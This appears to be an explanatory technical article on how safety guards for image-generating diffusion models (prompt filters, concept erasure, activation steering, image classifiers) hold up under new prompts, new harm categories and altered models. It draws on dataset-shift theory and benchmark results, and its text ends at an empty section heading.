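# How safety guards for image-generating diffusion models generalise to new prompts, new harm categories and altered models

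## Image generators, their safety guards and three kinds of change

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most generators studied in image-safety research are diffusion models, networks that start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. A generator that can illustrate a book can also produce nudity, gore, hateful imagery and convincing fake photographs, so developers and researchers add safety guards. A guard is any mechanism meant to stop a generator from producing harmful images, whether a filter outside the model or a change inside it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the common aim as suppressing unsafe content while disturbing the model's general performance as little as possible.

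Developers build a guard using a set of risky prompts, a list of harms and one version of a model. Later, users write other prompts, new kinds of harm appear, and someone retrains or replaces the model. How much protection remains has to be tested, and it depends a good deal on where the guard sits in the generator.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is the usual test case because its weights are open and it is widely used. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had produced over 12 billion images, about 80 per cent of the AI images then on the internet. The model follows the design set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

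Given a prompt such as "a boxer resting between rounds, oil painting", the generator splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors called embeddings. Stable Diffusion's encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The embeddings depend only on the prompt, since no image exists yet.

The image begins as random noise in a compressed form called the latent. Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses a picture and a decoder network that restores it, and then ran the diffusion on the compressed version. With eightfold compression along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, which takes much less computation to process. Another network, the denoiser, estimates the noise in the current latent, and the sampler subtracts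 part of that estimate. These two steps then repeat. The main experiments in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 rounds per image. After the final round, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

The prompt guides this process through cross-attention. Each location in the latent receives information from the text embeddings, weighted by relevance. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this mechanism for Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the older type of denoiser. A U-Net works at several resolutions, and *Generative Models* (2026) states that the text enters mainly at the coarser ones in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Newer models such as FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a diffusion transformer instead. In FLUX.1, the early blocks process text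 and image tokens as two streams that exchange information in both directions, and the later blocks merge them into one sequence.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, has the denoiser predict the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt's embeddings $c$ and once without them. The sampler then uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t)\big),$$

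where $z_t$ is the current latent and a larger guidance scale $s$ ties the picture more closely to the prompt.

### Where the guards sit

A prompt filter acts before an image is generated. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words, which Midjourney appears to use. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports this, but notes that companies disclose little, and describes DALL-E 3's safeguards as a combination of word lists, a language model and an image classifier.

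Liu and colleagues' own filter compares meanings instead of spellings. It passes the embeddings from the generator's text encoder through a small trained layer and blocks the prompt if the result lies within a set distance of any concept on a blocklist. An operator can add a concept to the list without retraining anything. However, they trained the layer itself on 578 harmful concepts and 32,528 unsafe prompts that a language model wrote, each prompt paired with a harmless version ("a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed"). The layer also depends on the text encoder used in its training.

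Some guards accept the prompt but alter its embedding. SAFREE, which *When Safety Collides* (2026) counts among the training-free methods, uses an orthogonal projection to remove the part of the embedding that points towards harmful meanings. It is still fitted to a list of harmful keywords, which someone has to write, and to one encoder's embedding space, where those keywords define the directions to remove.

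Safe Latent Diffusion works inside the denoising loop. To the two predictions of classifier-free guidance, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third, for a text $S$ that names unsafe concepts, and they steer away from it:

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,\big(\epsilon(z_t,c) - \epsilon(z_t) - \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t,S) - \epsilon(z_t)]\big).$$

The weight $\mu$ is zero except in the elements of the latent that the prompt would push towards the unsafe concepts. The guard applies no correction during an early warm-up period, so that the picture keeps its overall composition. For the boxer, the correction should be small unless the denoiser's prediction for the prompt comes close to its prediction for "violence" or "blood". Both words are on the list, which has twenty entries and follows the content policies of deployed generators. The guard has no training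 data of its own, so it depends on that list and on what the denoiser learned about those words from its training images.

Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept when asked. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) tested eleven methods that erase or unlearn concepts, and sorted them by whether they edit the text conditioning, damp the attention that carries text into the image, or update weights more broadly. Erasure is fitted to the chosen concept, to the prompts or images used to represent it, and to one saved copy of the weights. The protection is then part of the weights, so an operator has no separate guard to inspect or update. Xue and colleagues leave the weights alone and shift the denoiser's activations, the intermediate values inside the network, while the image forms. They learned the directions of those shifts from pairs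 of harmful prompts and minimally rewritten safe ones.

A safety check can start before the image is complete. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the sampler predicts the final image from a partly denoised latent, scores that prediction with a safety function, and adjusts the text embedding in the safer direction. The safety function was developed on clean images, but the early predictions are only rough estimates of a clean image, so the function is slightly mismatched to its inputs from the start.

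The last guard is a classifier that checks the finished image. Stable Diffusion's own code includes such a safety checker, which withholds images that it classes as inappropriate. How an image classifier labels an image depends on the images and labels it was trained on, not on the prompt. The classifier also protects users only if the operator runs it. Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that generated, apparently without restriction, the kind of images that the checker withholds.

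*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) adds one more family, filtering the training data before the model is trained. Stable Diffusion's developers kept images that the dataset's makers had marked as potentially inappropriate. This is partly why so many guards for Stable Diffusion are applied after training.

### New prompts, new harms, new models

Xue and colleagues state that a guard trained for one distribution of risks has to stay effective under new prompts, new categories or new model states.

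Prompt shift means that users' prompts differ in wording, language, style or length from those the guard was fitted to, while the harm categories stay the same. For example, a guard fitted to short English descriptions of violent scenes may receive a request for the same kind of scene in Hindi, or in eighty words that include details of lenses, lighting and brushwork. Xue and colleagues note that the tokenizer may cut off a prompt that exceeds the encoder's limit, so the image may be generated from only part of what the user typed.

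Category shift occurs when a request involves a kind of harm that was absent from the guard's training data or concept list. For example, a pupil might ask a school's drawing tool for a hateful caricature of a classmate's religion when the tool's guard was built to block nudity and gore. Researchers simulate this with a held-out category, which they exclude when fitting the guard and then use to test it. Xue and colleagues fitted their method to six categories and treated sexual content as the new one, although they gave the method a few examples from that category. Category shift is not always easy to separate from prompt shift. Liu and colleagues built one test set by replacing the listed concepts with synonyms, and another from 145 concepts that never appeared in training. A synonym is clearly a change of wording, but a new concept close to a listed one could count as either kind of shift.

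Model-state shift is a change to the generator behind the guard, for example by fine-tuning, compression or replacement with another base model. In an example from Alam and colleagues, a provider erases "nudity" from a model and later trains it further on classical sculpture or beach photography. This is benign fine-tuning, which means further training on harmless data with no intention of weakening the model's safety. The provider has not changed the prompts or the list of harms, and may have no reason to repeat the safety tests.

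Xue and colleagues describe the generator as a chain of distributions in which the prompts determine the embeddings, the embeddings (together with the latent and the step) determine the denoiser's activations, and the activations determine the images. A new prompt distribution, including one that asks for an unfamiliar category, therefore changes all the later distributions. A new denoiser changes the activations and the images even when every prompt stays the same. If the fine-tuning also alters the text encoder, as the lightest procedure tested by Alam and colleagues does, the embeddings change as well.

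A prompt filter with its own unchanged copy of the text encoder classifies the boxer prompt the same way before and after somebody fine-tunes the denoiser. The filter is still as accurate on text, but a prompt it approves may now produce a different picture. Rewording a prompt affects an image classifier only through the pictures, while a model with a new visual style affects it directly. Xue and colleagues argue from the chain that interventions on activations can be more stable under prompt shift than interventions on the prompt alone. That may well be right, but the activations shift too, so the chain alone does not establish it and measurements are needed.

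### Counting unsafe images

To measure a guard, researchers feed a fixed set of prompts to the generator and let a detector judge the results. Three prompt sets recur:

- I2P, from Schramowski and colleagues, holds 4,703 prompts taken from real users, in seven categories from self-harm to sexual content, and some of its prompts look harmless on the page.
- ViSU is a collection of harmful prompts from a project on removing unsafe concepts from CLIP, with categories such as nudity, weapons and blood.
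- COCO is a large set of everyday photographs with captions, which Alam and colleagues use as harmless training data.

The detectors are themselves classifiers, and their reliability is a subject of its own:

- NudeNet looks for exposed body parts and reports each find with a confidence score.
- Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with a stored set of reference embeddings and returns safe or unsafe according to the closest match.
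- LLaVA-Guard is a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together, which its developers built to judge the safety of images.

Xue and colleagues count an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it; Alam and colleagues pair NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard.

Because a generator starts from fresh noise each time, one prompt can yield both safe and unsafe pictures. Studies therefore draw several images per prompt and report one or both of two rates. Let $N$ be the number of prompts, $K$ the number of images for each, and $b_{i,k}$ equal to 1 if the detector marks image $k$ of prompt $i$ as unsafe and 0 otherwise. The image-level unsafe rate is the share of all images that the detector marks unsafe:

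$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k}.$$

The prompt-level unsafe rate is the share of prompts with at least one such image:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{i,k}.$$

Some papers, that of Xue and colleagues among them, call these line-level and prompt-level ASR, for attack success rate, even where the prompts come from ordinary users. A toy case with three prompts and four images each shows how far apart the two can lie:

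| Prompt | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | At least one unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |

Four of the twelve images are unsafe, so the image-level rate is 33 per cent. Two of the three prompts produced an unsafe image, so the prompt-level rate is 67 per cent. If a guard removes two of the three unsafe images for prompt C, the image-level rate halves to 17 per cent, but the prompt-level rate stays at 67 per cent. The guard halves the risk for a user who generates a single image, but makes little difference to one who keeps generating images until an unsafe one appears.

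The prompt-level rate also depends on $K$, because each extra image is another chance of failure, so studies that draw different numbers of images can't be compared on it. Xue and colleagues drew ten images per prompt. On I2P, FLUX.1 Dev without an added guard had an image-level rate of 24.7 per cent and a prompt-level rate of 54.0 per cent. If each image had independently had a 24.7 per cent chance of being unsafe, about 94 per cent of the prompts would have produced at least one unsafe image. The unsafe images must therefore be concentrated on some of the prompts, and a guard's score will depend heavily on whether it blocks unsafe images for those prompts.

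## Why a guard fitted to one distribution fails on another

An unsafe rate is an average over one set of prompts, so it can change when users send other prompts, even if the guard and the generator stay the same. In statistical terms, the test prompts and the users' prompts come from two distributions, where a distribution gives the probability of each combination of an input and its correct label, "safe" or "unsafe". In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2011) recommend the term "dataset shift" for any difference between the training distribution and the one in use.

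The theory mostly concerns classifiers, which assign a label to each input, as prompt filters and image checkers do. Much of the reasoning also applies to concept erasure and steering, which are not classifiers, if we count a prompt as blocked whenever these methods suppress the image it would otherwise have produced.

### Inputs, shares and rules

Let $x$ be the input to a guard and $y$ its correct label. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but $P(y\mid x)$, the probability that a given input is unsafe, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. Prompt shift is a kind of covariate shift, because a request for a violent scene is just as unsafe in Hindi as in English.

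Even when the correct labelling rule stays the same, a change in the inputs (covariate shift) can harm any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, as *Shift Happens* (2021) points out. A Bayes-optimal classifier makes the best possible decision for every input. A guard fitted to short English prompts may have learned the right rule for those and an arbitrary one for Hindi prompts, because its training never penalised mistakes on them.

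In prior probability shift, the share of unsafe inputs $P(y)$ changes, but unsafe and safe inputs each look the same as before. This happens when a developer tests a guard on a set that is half unsafe and then installs it in a service where one prompt in a hundred is unsafe. This shift is separate from the three defined earlier and can accompany any of them.

Concept shift is a change in the rule that determines which prompts are safe. If an operator decides to ban realistic pictures of politicians, prompts for those pictures become unsafe even though their wording hasn't changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three cases. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule, because such changes are external to the learning procedure.

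Category shift can be either covariate or concept shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and the size of each group changes. In these terms, a new harm category is a group whose share was zero in training. The guard on the school's drawing tool, for example, covers nudity and gore but not hateful caricature. If the training data held no such caricatures, the guard had no examples to learn from, which is covariate shift. If the data held some that were labelled safe because nobody was checking for hate, the guard learned to let them through and that rule has to change, which is concept shift.

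Model-state shift affects guards differently depending on their input. For an image checker, pictures in a new style are covariate shift. A prompt filter may receive the same prompts as before, but if a prompt counts as unsafe when it leads to an unsafe picture, a new generator changes which prompts are unsafe, which is concept shift.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt filter scores each prompt and blocks those scoring above 1.5. The scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 for safe prompts and 3 for unsafe prompts from familiar categories. The filter then catches 93.3 per cent of these unsafe prompts (its recall) and wrongly blocks 6.7 per cent of safe ones (its false positive rate).

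Now a new category arrives. Its prompts have something in common with the familiar ones, but not much, and their scores have mean 1. The filter catches only 30.9 per cent of them. An operator can restore the old recall by lowering the threshold to −0.5, at a cost that makes the service close to useless:

| Unsafe prompts | Threshold | Recall | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories (mean 3) | 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
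| New category (mean 1) | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| New category (mean 1) | −0.5 | 93.3% | 69.1% |

A compromise threshold of 0.5 would still miss 30.9 per cent of prompts in the new category and block 30.9 per cent of safe prompts. The scores of the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them well.

The same filter's precision, the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, falls when unsafe prompts are rarer, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. If 10 per cent of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, and all of those are familiar, the filter blocks 933 of the 1,000 unsafe prompts and 601 of the 9,000 safe ones, so its precision is about 61 per cent. If only 1 per cent are unsafe, it blocks 93 unsafe prompts and 661 safe ones, and precision falls to about 12 per cent. A developer who reports only recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test set would not notice that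 most of the prompts blocked in the second case were safe.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues show that a change in the proportion of each class also moves the best decision boundary. Here, with 1 per cent of prompts unsafe, a threshold of about 3.0 gives the fewest total errors, but the filter then misses half of the unsafe prompts. Counting all errors equally is therefore a poor way to set a safety threshold when harm is rare. The operator has to decide how many wrongly blocked prompts are as bad as one missed unsafe prompt.

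### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will work on another, the target. Their own example is a spam filter that learns from one group of users' email and then serves somebody new. Leaving aside an allowance for finite samples, their main result is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

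Here $h$ is the trained classifier, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates on the source and the target. $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers that training could have produced, which for the filter above is the set of all thresholds.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ measures how different the source and target inputs are for classifiers in $\mathcal H$. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest difference between those fractions over all pairs. Estimating it requires no labels, so a developer could use a log of users' prompts that nobody has reviewed. In practice, Ben-David and colleagues approximate a divergence of this type by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Higher accuracy indicates a larger divergence.

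The joint error $\lambda$ is the sum of source and target error for $h^*$, the classifier in $\mathcal H$ that makes this sum smallest.

The bound follows from three inequalities. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

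To calculate the terms for the filter, suppose half the prompts are safe in both distributions, and the unsafe half are familiar in the source but new in the target. The source error is 6.7 per cent, and half the divergence is 34 per cent. The best single threshold for both distributions is about 1.05. Its errors are about 9 per cent on the source and 33 per cent on the target, which sum to a $\lambda$ of 42 per cent. If the target were identical to the source, $\lambda$ would be 13 per cent.

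More source data can't solve this problem. Another million familiar prompts would give a more precise estimate of the threshold of 1.5, but the scores of the new category would still lie among those of safe prompts. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the set performs well on both distributions, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to find a good one for the target. They also analyse training on a mixture of source and target examples, where the divergence matters less as the weight on target examples grows. Mixed training would help the filter only a little, because even the best threshold for the new category has an error of 31 per cent.

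The filter needs a different score, based on features that separate the new category from harmless prompts. Allowing a richer set of classifiers can lower $\lambda$, but it can also increase the divergence, because there are more pairs of classifiers that can disagree. A new category doesn't have to raise $\lambda$. If its prompts also scored around 3, the filter would handle them without any change. Whether it does depends on the geometry of unsafe concepts in the guard's feature space, which has to be measured.

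### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is one common reason a guard learns a score that separates familiar harms well but new ones badly. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. At least three features could separate the two groups: shape, number of white pixels (moons were smaller) and position. The network learned to use position. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot reveal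 which feature the network uses, because all three give the right answers on it.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

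A guard against violence could similarly come to rely on blood, and would then miss a strangling and block a picture of a blood donation. The blood donation prompt is safety-adjacent, meaning that it is harmless but close in meaning to a harm category. One shortcut can therefore cause both missed harms and wrongly blocked prompts, and moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other. More data of the same kind may not help much either, since Geirhos and colleagues report that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as datasets grow.

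The best measurement of this problem in prompt classifiers comes from language models, not image generators. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 in all, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. With the usual random split into training and test data, the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. When Fomin instead left one dataset out of training at a time and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

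Many of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6 per cent accuracy. Between 28 and 44 per cent of the most influential features were dataset-specific shortcuts. But the gap also appeared on datasets that contained both classes, so one-sided datasets do not explain all of it. Reweighting the examples, adversarial training and other standard remedies did not close it.

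Image guards can learn the same kind of shortcut. If a developer takes unsafe prompts from I2P and safe ones from COCO captions, a filter can do well by learning the difference between what people type into an image generator and how annotators describe a photograph. Latent Guard's paired training prompts, which differ in little except the harmful act, should make that shortcut less useful. The attacks and classifiers are different for image guards, so it is uncertain how much of Fomin's gap would reappear in them.

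### Equal scores, different guards

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that two guards with the same training data and the same design often fail in different ways. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different classifiers that perform equally well on data like the training data. Training then picks one of them more or less arbitrarily, for example through the random numbers that set the initial weights.

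Researchers trained the same image classifier, a ResNet-50, 50 times with different random seeds. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images was almost no use for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

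A second experiment more closely resembles the situation of an image checker used with a new generator. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point for their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

In the pixelation test, the differences between copies were far smaller than the average loss of 56 points, and for a change in brightness the copies differed by only 0.3 points. Still, a safety study that trains one guard and tests it on one new category gets only one of a range of possible results. If two guards score the same on familiar prompts and one does a few points better on a held-out category, researchers need several training runs to tell whether its method is better or its random seed was lucky.

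### When the model itself changes

Changing the generator does not alter a prompt filter that has its own copy of the text encoder, but it can change which prompts produce unsafe pictures. A simpler bound from Ben-David and colleagues covers this case. If the prompts are the same before and after, the filter's new error is at most its old error plus the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. For example, if the filter was wrong on 7 per cent of prompts and fine-tuning changes the outcome from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, for 10 per cent, the new error is at most 17 per cent. A developer can estimate the difference by comparing pictures that both models generate from the same prompts.

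When a guard takes the model's activations as input, changing the model can change those inputs. Xue and colleagues define a safe region as all the points whose risk score is at or below a threshold, and the points can be activations as well as text. If a developer fine-tunes the denoiser but keeps the score and the threshold, the activations for the boxer prompt may cross the boundary, which is covariate shift inside the model. Fine-tuning may also change what a given activation leads to in the picture, so that the rule shifts together with the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered combined shifts of this kind currently "impossible to solve", but they were writing about the general case, with no restriction on the change. After light fine-tuning the activations may move only a little, and a developer who still has the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model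 and refit the guard.

Concept erasure stores the guard in the same weights that fine-tuning updates, so fine-tuning changes the guard itself. The bound compares the errors of one fixed classifier on two distributions, so it does not apply once the guard has changed, and the old test result applies only to the old weights. The erasure may therefore weaken even for the prompts and categories it was fitted to. For example, training on photographs of sculpture rewards good pictures of sculpture, but it does not reward keeping "nudity" erased or directly reward bringing it back. Theory alone cannot settle whether the erasure survives fine-tuning, and Alam and colleagues are among those who have measured it.

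### The size of the loss

The theory gives an upper bound on a guard's error on the target, not a prediction of how much protection the guard will lose. A particular guard may lose far less than the bound allows, or nothing. In the worked example, the three terms of the bound add up to 83 per cent, while the filter's actual error on the target is 38 per cent. Calculating $\lambda$ also requires labelled examples from the target, which do not exist for a harm that nobody anticipated.

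The allowance for finite samples loosens the bound further, and it grows with the flexibility of the set of classifiers. With 10,000 unlabelled prompts from each distribution and 95 per cent confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues gives an allowance of about 0.19 for a single threshold. For a linear classifier on 768 features, still very simple by the standards of modern guards, it gives about 4.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound then rules nothing out.

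Better estimates of the terms would not fully solve the problem, because two guards from the same set of classifiers, with the same source error, have the same bound for a given target but can still perform differently on it. D'Amour and colleagues trained classifiers that were alike in this way, and their accuracy on altered images differed by several percentage points. A developer who wants to know how much worse a guard will perform on a new category or model has to test that guard on it.

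## Prompt filters and unfamiliar wording

Researchers have tested prompt filters on synonyms, real users' prompts, English dialects and mixtures of languages. Latent Guard is the main example here because Liu and colleagues released its training data and tested it on wording absent from that data.

### How Latent Guard checks a prompt

Latent Guard's trained layer has 1.3 million parameters, against 63 million in the text encoder, which training leaves unchanged. The layer takes the embeddings of the prompt and of one concept from the list. Through cross-attention, it weights each word of the prompt by its relevance to that concept. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to the last word. The output is a vector $h_{p,c}$ for the prompt, which depends on the concept, and a vector $h_c$ for the concept itself. The filter blocks the prompt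 if

$$\min_{c \in C} D(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma,$$

where $C$ is the concept list, $D$ is the cosine distance and $\gamma$ is the threshold. One close match is enough, so at a fixed threshold a longer list can catch more harm but can also block more harmless prompts. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

Contrastive training pulls a concept's vector towards that of an unsafe prompt containing it, and pushes it away from those of other unsafe prompts and of safe ones, including the harmless rewrite of the same prompt. When Liu and colleagues left out the safe prompts, the AUC fell only from 0.985 to 0.922 on explicit prompts, but from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms. Without safe prompts, the layer apparently learned to detect little more than the listed words.

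The training and test prompts make up CoPro, a dataset that covers 723 concepts. Liu and colleagues had a language model write the unsafe prompts and told it to use at most 20 words and include the exact concept word. The filter is therefore fitted to short English sentences that name the harm, and its CoPro scores don't measure how it handles an 80-word prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that machine-written data may differ from what users type, and that an operator may need to add data that resembles real inputs.

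### Synonyms and new concepts

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with four alternatives: a word list, CLIPScore, BERTScore and a language model with seven billion parameters. CLIPScore and BERTScore use existing embeddings, without further training, to compare prompts with listed concepts. The language model judged each prompt without a list. Half the test prompts were safe, so a filter that lets everything through has an accuracy of 0.5.

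| Filter | Trained concepts, explicit | Trained concepts, synonyms | New concepts, explicit | New concepts, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| CLIPScore | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.572 |
| BERTScore | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.739 | 0.594 |
| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.757 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.867 | 0.824 |

The word list did best on explicit prompts with new concepts, where the unsafe prompts were written to contain a listed word. With synonyms, it did no better than guessing, and Latent Guard's score fell by about four points. The language model's score did not fall, though it took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

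Before testing the filter on 145 new concepts, Liu and colleagues added those concepts to its list. The test therefore shows that the trained layer can use concepts it was not trained on, so the list can be edited, but not that the filter catches harms nobody has listed. When they kept only a tenth of the new list, accuracy on explicit prompts fell from 0.867 to 0.620. The same cut to the list of trained concepts lowered it only from 0.868 to 0.810. Perhaps the layer can recognise the harms it was trained on more generally, but depends on the list for others.

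The variety of training concepts also matters. Reducing their number from 578 to 75 lowered the AUC on explicit prompts with new concepts from 0.944 to 0.884.

### Prompts that name no harm

Liu and colleagues also tested the filters on two outside datasets, using the list of concepts from training. Unsafe Diffusion contains prompts from Lexica, a site that collects users' prompts and images. I2P++ combines the I2P prompts with harmless COCO captions.

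| Filter | Unsafe Diffusion, accuracy | I2P++, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.472 | 0.485 |
| CLIPScore | 0.726 | 0.526 |
| BERTScore | 0.699 | 0.671 |
| Language model | 0.752 | 0.650 |
| Latent Guard | 0.794 | 0.701 |

Latent Guard still leads, but Liu and colleagues retuned the thresholds on each outside set, which an operator with unlabelled prompts can't do. The AUC, which needs no threshold, was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++, so the filter also ranked prompts less well than on CoPro. The concept list did help, since an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier with the same architecture and training prompts reached accuracies of only 0.737 and 0.654.

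I2P is hard for these filters because many of its prompts do not name a harm. For example, no word in "the field after the battle, oil painting, deep reds" would be on a typical blocklist, yet the generator may well produce an image of corpses if the battle scenes in its training data contained them. A text filter has no access to what the denoiser learned from those scenes. Whether a prompt names a harm is evidently a poor guide to whether the image will show it. In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 and NudeNet together flagged 36 per cent of the images from I2P prompts, but only 23 per cent of those from CoPro's explicit prompts.

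The I2P labels are also imprecise. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that only 32 per cent of the images generated from I2P prompts were risky. They attribute much of the risk in I2P and similar sets to ambiguous wording and the randomness of the generator. It is debatable whether a filter is wrong to allow a prompt that gives a harmless image two times out of three, but the accuracy score counts this as a mistake.

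Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, did all their tuning on CoProV2, a related dataset, and then measured the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged on the other sets. They included GuardT2I, a filter that decodes the text encoder's embeddings back into plain text and moderates that text. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results were:

| Prompt set | No guard | Latent Guard | GuardT2I |
|---|---|---|---|
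| CoProV2 | 51% | 6% | 7% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 10% | 11% |
| I2P | 36% | 16% | 9% |

Latent Guard removed 88 per cent of the flagged images on CoProV2 but only 56 per cent on I2P. Liu and colleagues had reported a much lower rate on I2P, 6.6 per cent. Their retuned threshold may explain part of the difference, although the two studies may also have differed in other settings.

Adversarial prompts are a separate problem, and *AEIOU* (2024) cautions that a defence that withstands one type may fail against another.

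### Results by type of harm

An average over all unsafe prompts can hide large differences between harms. T2I-RiskyPrompt divides 6,432 prompts into 14 subcategories, which Zhang and colleagues derived from the usage policies of seven platforms and companies. They ran two text filters in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4. One was a word list and the other was NSFW-T, an open-source classifier built on a small language model. They measured the prompt-level unsafe rate with two images per prompt. Some of the results are:

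| Subcategory | No filter | Word list | NSFW-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% |
| Other disturbing content | 78.9% | 29.4% | 39.3% |
| Illegal trade | 52.6% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% |
| Cartoon characters | 82.6% | 3.0% | 58.8% |
| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 14 (calculated from the subcategories) | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% |

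NSFW-T nearly eliminated explicit pornography but had little effect on logos and cartoon characters, which it was not designed to detect. The word list appears to do better almost everywhere, unlike on I2P++. But Zhang and colleagues wrote this list for the benchmark's categories, because existing lists covered too few of them. They also had GPT-4o polish every prompt to make the intended risk clear, then discarded prompts whose images did not show it. The benchmark is therefore close to a best case for a word list. Their conclusion that risk is easier to detect in prompts than in images may not hold for prompts as vague as those in I2P.

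These rates cover only risky prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score of zero. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters on 2,216 prompts from the benchmark and 2,400 harmless prompts adapted from COCO captions. NSFW-T caught 71.6 per cent of the risky prompts and wrongly blocked 15.6 per cent of the harmless ones. Latent Guard, at its default threshold, caught 37.3 per cent and wrongly blocked 3.8 per cent. OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial text classifier, caught 30.0 per cent and wrongly blocked 0.2 per cent. Latent Guard's low recall probably reflects unfamiliar categories as well as unfamiliar wording, since T2I-RiskyPrompt includes copyright and political content.

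### Dialects

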